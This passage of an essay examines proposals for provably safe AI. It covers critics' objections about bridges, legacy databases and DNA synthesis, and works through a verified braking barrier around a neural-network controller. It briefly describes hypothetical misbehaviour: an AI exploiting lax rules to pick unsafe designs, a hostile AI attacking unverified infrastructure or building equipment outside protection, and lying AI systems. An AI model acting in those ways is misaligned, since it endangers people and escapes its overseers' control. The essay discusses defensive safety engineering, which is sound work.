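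Dickson had predicted something close to this. He expected AI to help with proofs but thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. Tegmark and Omohundro had conceded that turning everything a system knows into formal code might require human-level AI, which some researchers would consider too late. Two years of progress have made ε much easier to reduce but have helped far less with δ.

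### The bridge and the database

Omohundro's other main reply was that critics had misunderstood which systems he wanted to prove safe. He had in mind the infrastructure that an AI might attack, such as computers, power grids and DNA synthesisers. He was not proposing to prove arbitrary programs or neural networks safe, which nobody can do in general, even for ordinary software. But engineers can design a system so that a proof is possible, as they did with the adder. He said that detecting bad thoughts in a huge network was not among the easier applications that he and Tegmark were proposing.

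This position is much more defensible than some of the 2023 paper, in which Tegmark and Omohundro say that anyone who wants to be sure an AI system never lies should run only versions that provably don't. Meeting that requirement would mean defining lying formally and proving something about the AI system's own behaviour. A proof that a power station's software has no exploitable bug requires neither.

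Omohundro gave bridge design as an example of engineering whose models people rightly trust. There are about five million bridges, and they rarely fall down. An engineer could write the rules of bridge design in Lean, and an AI system that designed a bridge would have to prove that it had followed them.

A commenter replied that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. He thought he could easily design a bridge to collapse while obeying every rule. Suppose one in 10,000 of the designs that follow the rules is dangerous. An engineer who isn't looking for a dangerous design is unlikely to pick one, but someone who can search through a million designs will find about a hundred to choose from. An AI system could also pick a dangerous design without being malicious. If it searches for the cheapest design that the rules permit, it may choose one that is unsafe,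 because designers can save the most steel where the rules are too lax.

Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand powerful adversaries and said that people need much stricter ones, based on more detailed physics. For Rowhammer, he suggested modelling the electrical behaviour of memory chips, working out every pattern of reads that can flip a bit, and rewriting programs so that they never produce those patterns. This could work now that people have discovered Rowhammer, but it would not have helped before 2014.

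He also brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in March 2024 when a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The proof is hopeless with a model based on fundamental physics and trivial with a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. No level of detail in between is obviously correct. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but engineers can limit the probability of failure and the damage it does.

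The clearest objection came from a commenter who was enthusiastic about programs that carry their own proofs, and it did not depend on physics. He thought a C program could come with a proof that it never reads outside its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But he imagined the program sending requests over the internet to an old database server, running MySQL 5.1.32, with an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests would trigger. He asked how anyone could prove that the program would never send that series.

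The program's author could prove that it never affects anything outside itself, but such a program would be useless. If the program does affect other systems, the theorem would have to cover the code of every system it might reach. This is the easy version of the problem, since a server is a finite computing system whose behaviour people can reproduce bit for bit. The commenter thought that proving a DNA sequence harmless to human biology was the same kind of task but far harder.

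Omohundro's focus on infrastructure suggests proving the property about the server. Its owner has the code and can prove that no series of requests will corrupt the data, without knowing anything about the sender. seL4 protects programs from one another in the same way. The proof is then about a system for which somebody has both a specification and a model.

The answer works for verified servers. Omohundro acknowledged that existing systems would be vulnerable until people replaced them, and that the transition might involve great hardship and loss of life. A database can be designed so that every request is safe, but the answer doesn't cover systems that nobody can rebuild, such as the human immune system. Another commenter added that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure.

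### A verified barrier around an unverified network

Engineers can still prove things about a device that contains a learned model, if they put a simple mechanism between the model and the world and prove that the mechanism works whatever the model does.

For example, a neural network might drive a warehouse cart along a straight aisle towards a wall. The cart is moving at speed v and is a distance d from the wall. The network can change the cart's acceleration every τ seconds, up to a maximum of a, and the brakes slow the cart at a rate of b. The cart needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, and the engineer wants this never to exceed d, so that the cart can always brake in time.

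Before each period, a small program assumes the worst about the network, namely that it will accelerate as hard as it can. The cart would then travel vτ + ½aτ² and reach a speed of v + aτ. The program lets the network have its way only if

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b ≤ d.

If the condition fails, the program applies the brakes. The proof is an induction like the one for the adder. Suppose the cart can stop in time at the start of a period. If the condition holds, the cart can still stop in time at the end of the period, whatever the network chose. If the condition fails, the cart brakes, and each metre it travels while braking reduces its stopping distance by a metre. So the cart never hits the wall. For example, if the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, with a tenth of a second between decisions,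 the program intervenes when the wall is less than about 1.31 metres away.

The proof would be the same length if the network had a billion parameters, or random ones. Rounding errors matter in the small program but not in the network. The proof also doesn't require anyone to specify what good steering is.

The proof still needs a small world model, which assumes that the brakes work at the stated rate, the sensor measures d correctly and the wall stays where it is. If the floor is wet and the brakes work at half the assumed rate, the cart will need 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second, and it may hit the wall. But the warehouse's owner can measure the brakes and keep the floor dry. She can build the surroundings to match the model, as a chip maker does, which gives the proof support that a proof about a car on a public road lacks.

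Similar barriers exist for software. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, used a language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They studied a common weakness in programs that open files. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a user who should see only the folder "reports" might request "reports/../passwords" to reach a file outside it. In a single attempt, their tool produced code that provably avoids this weakness. The theorem is about the code, and the language model that wrote it was as unpredictable as before. To learn what the theorem guarantees, a programmer has to read the specification rather than the model's weights.

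Omohundro's plan for DNA synthesisers also sets up a barrier. A synthesiser would make a sequence only if an authority had approved and digitally signed it, and would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with the machine. Engineers could try to prove that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. The theorem would depend on the cryptography and the tamper sensors, both of which people can test. Biologists would still have to use experiments and judgement to decide which sequences are safe to sign. Someone might also order several harmless pieces and join them elsewhere.

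A barrier can only enforce conditions that its designers can state and its sensors can detect. The cart may never hit the wall and still deliver the wrong medicine, and no simple formula in v and d would prevent that. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.
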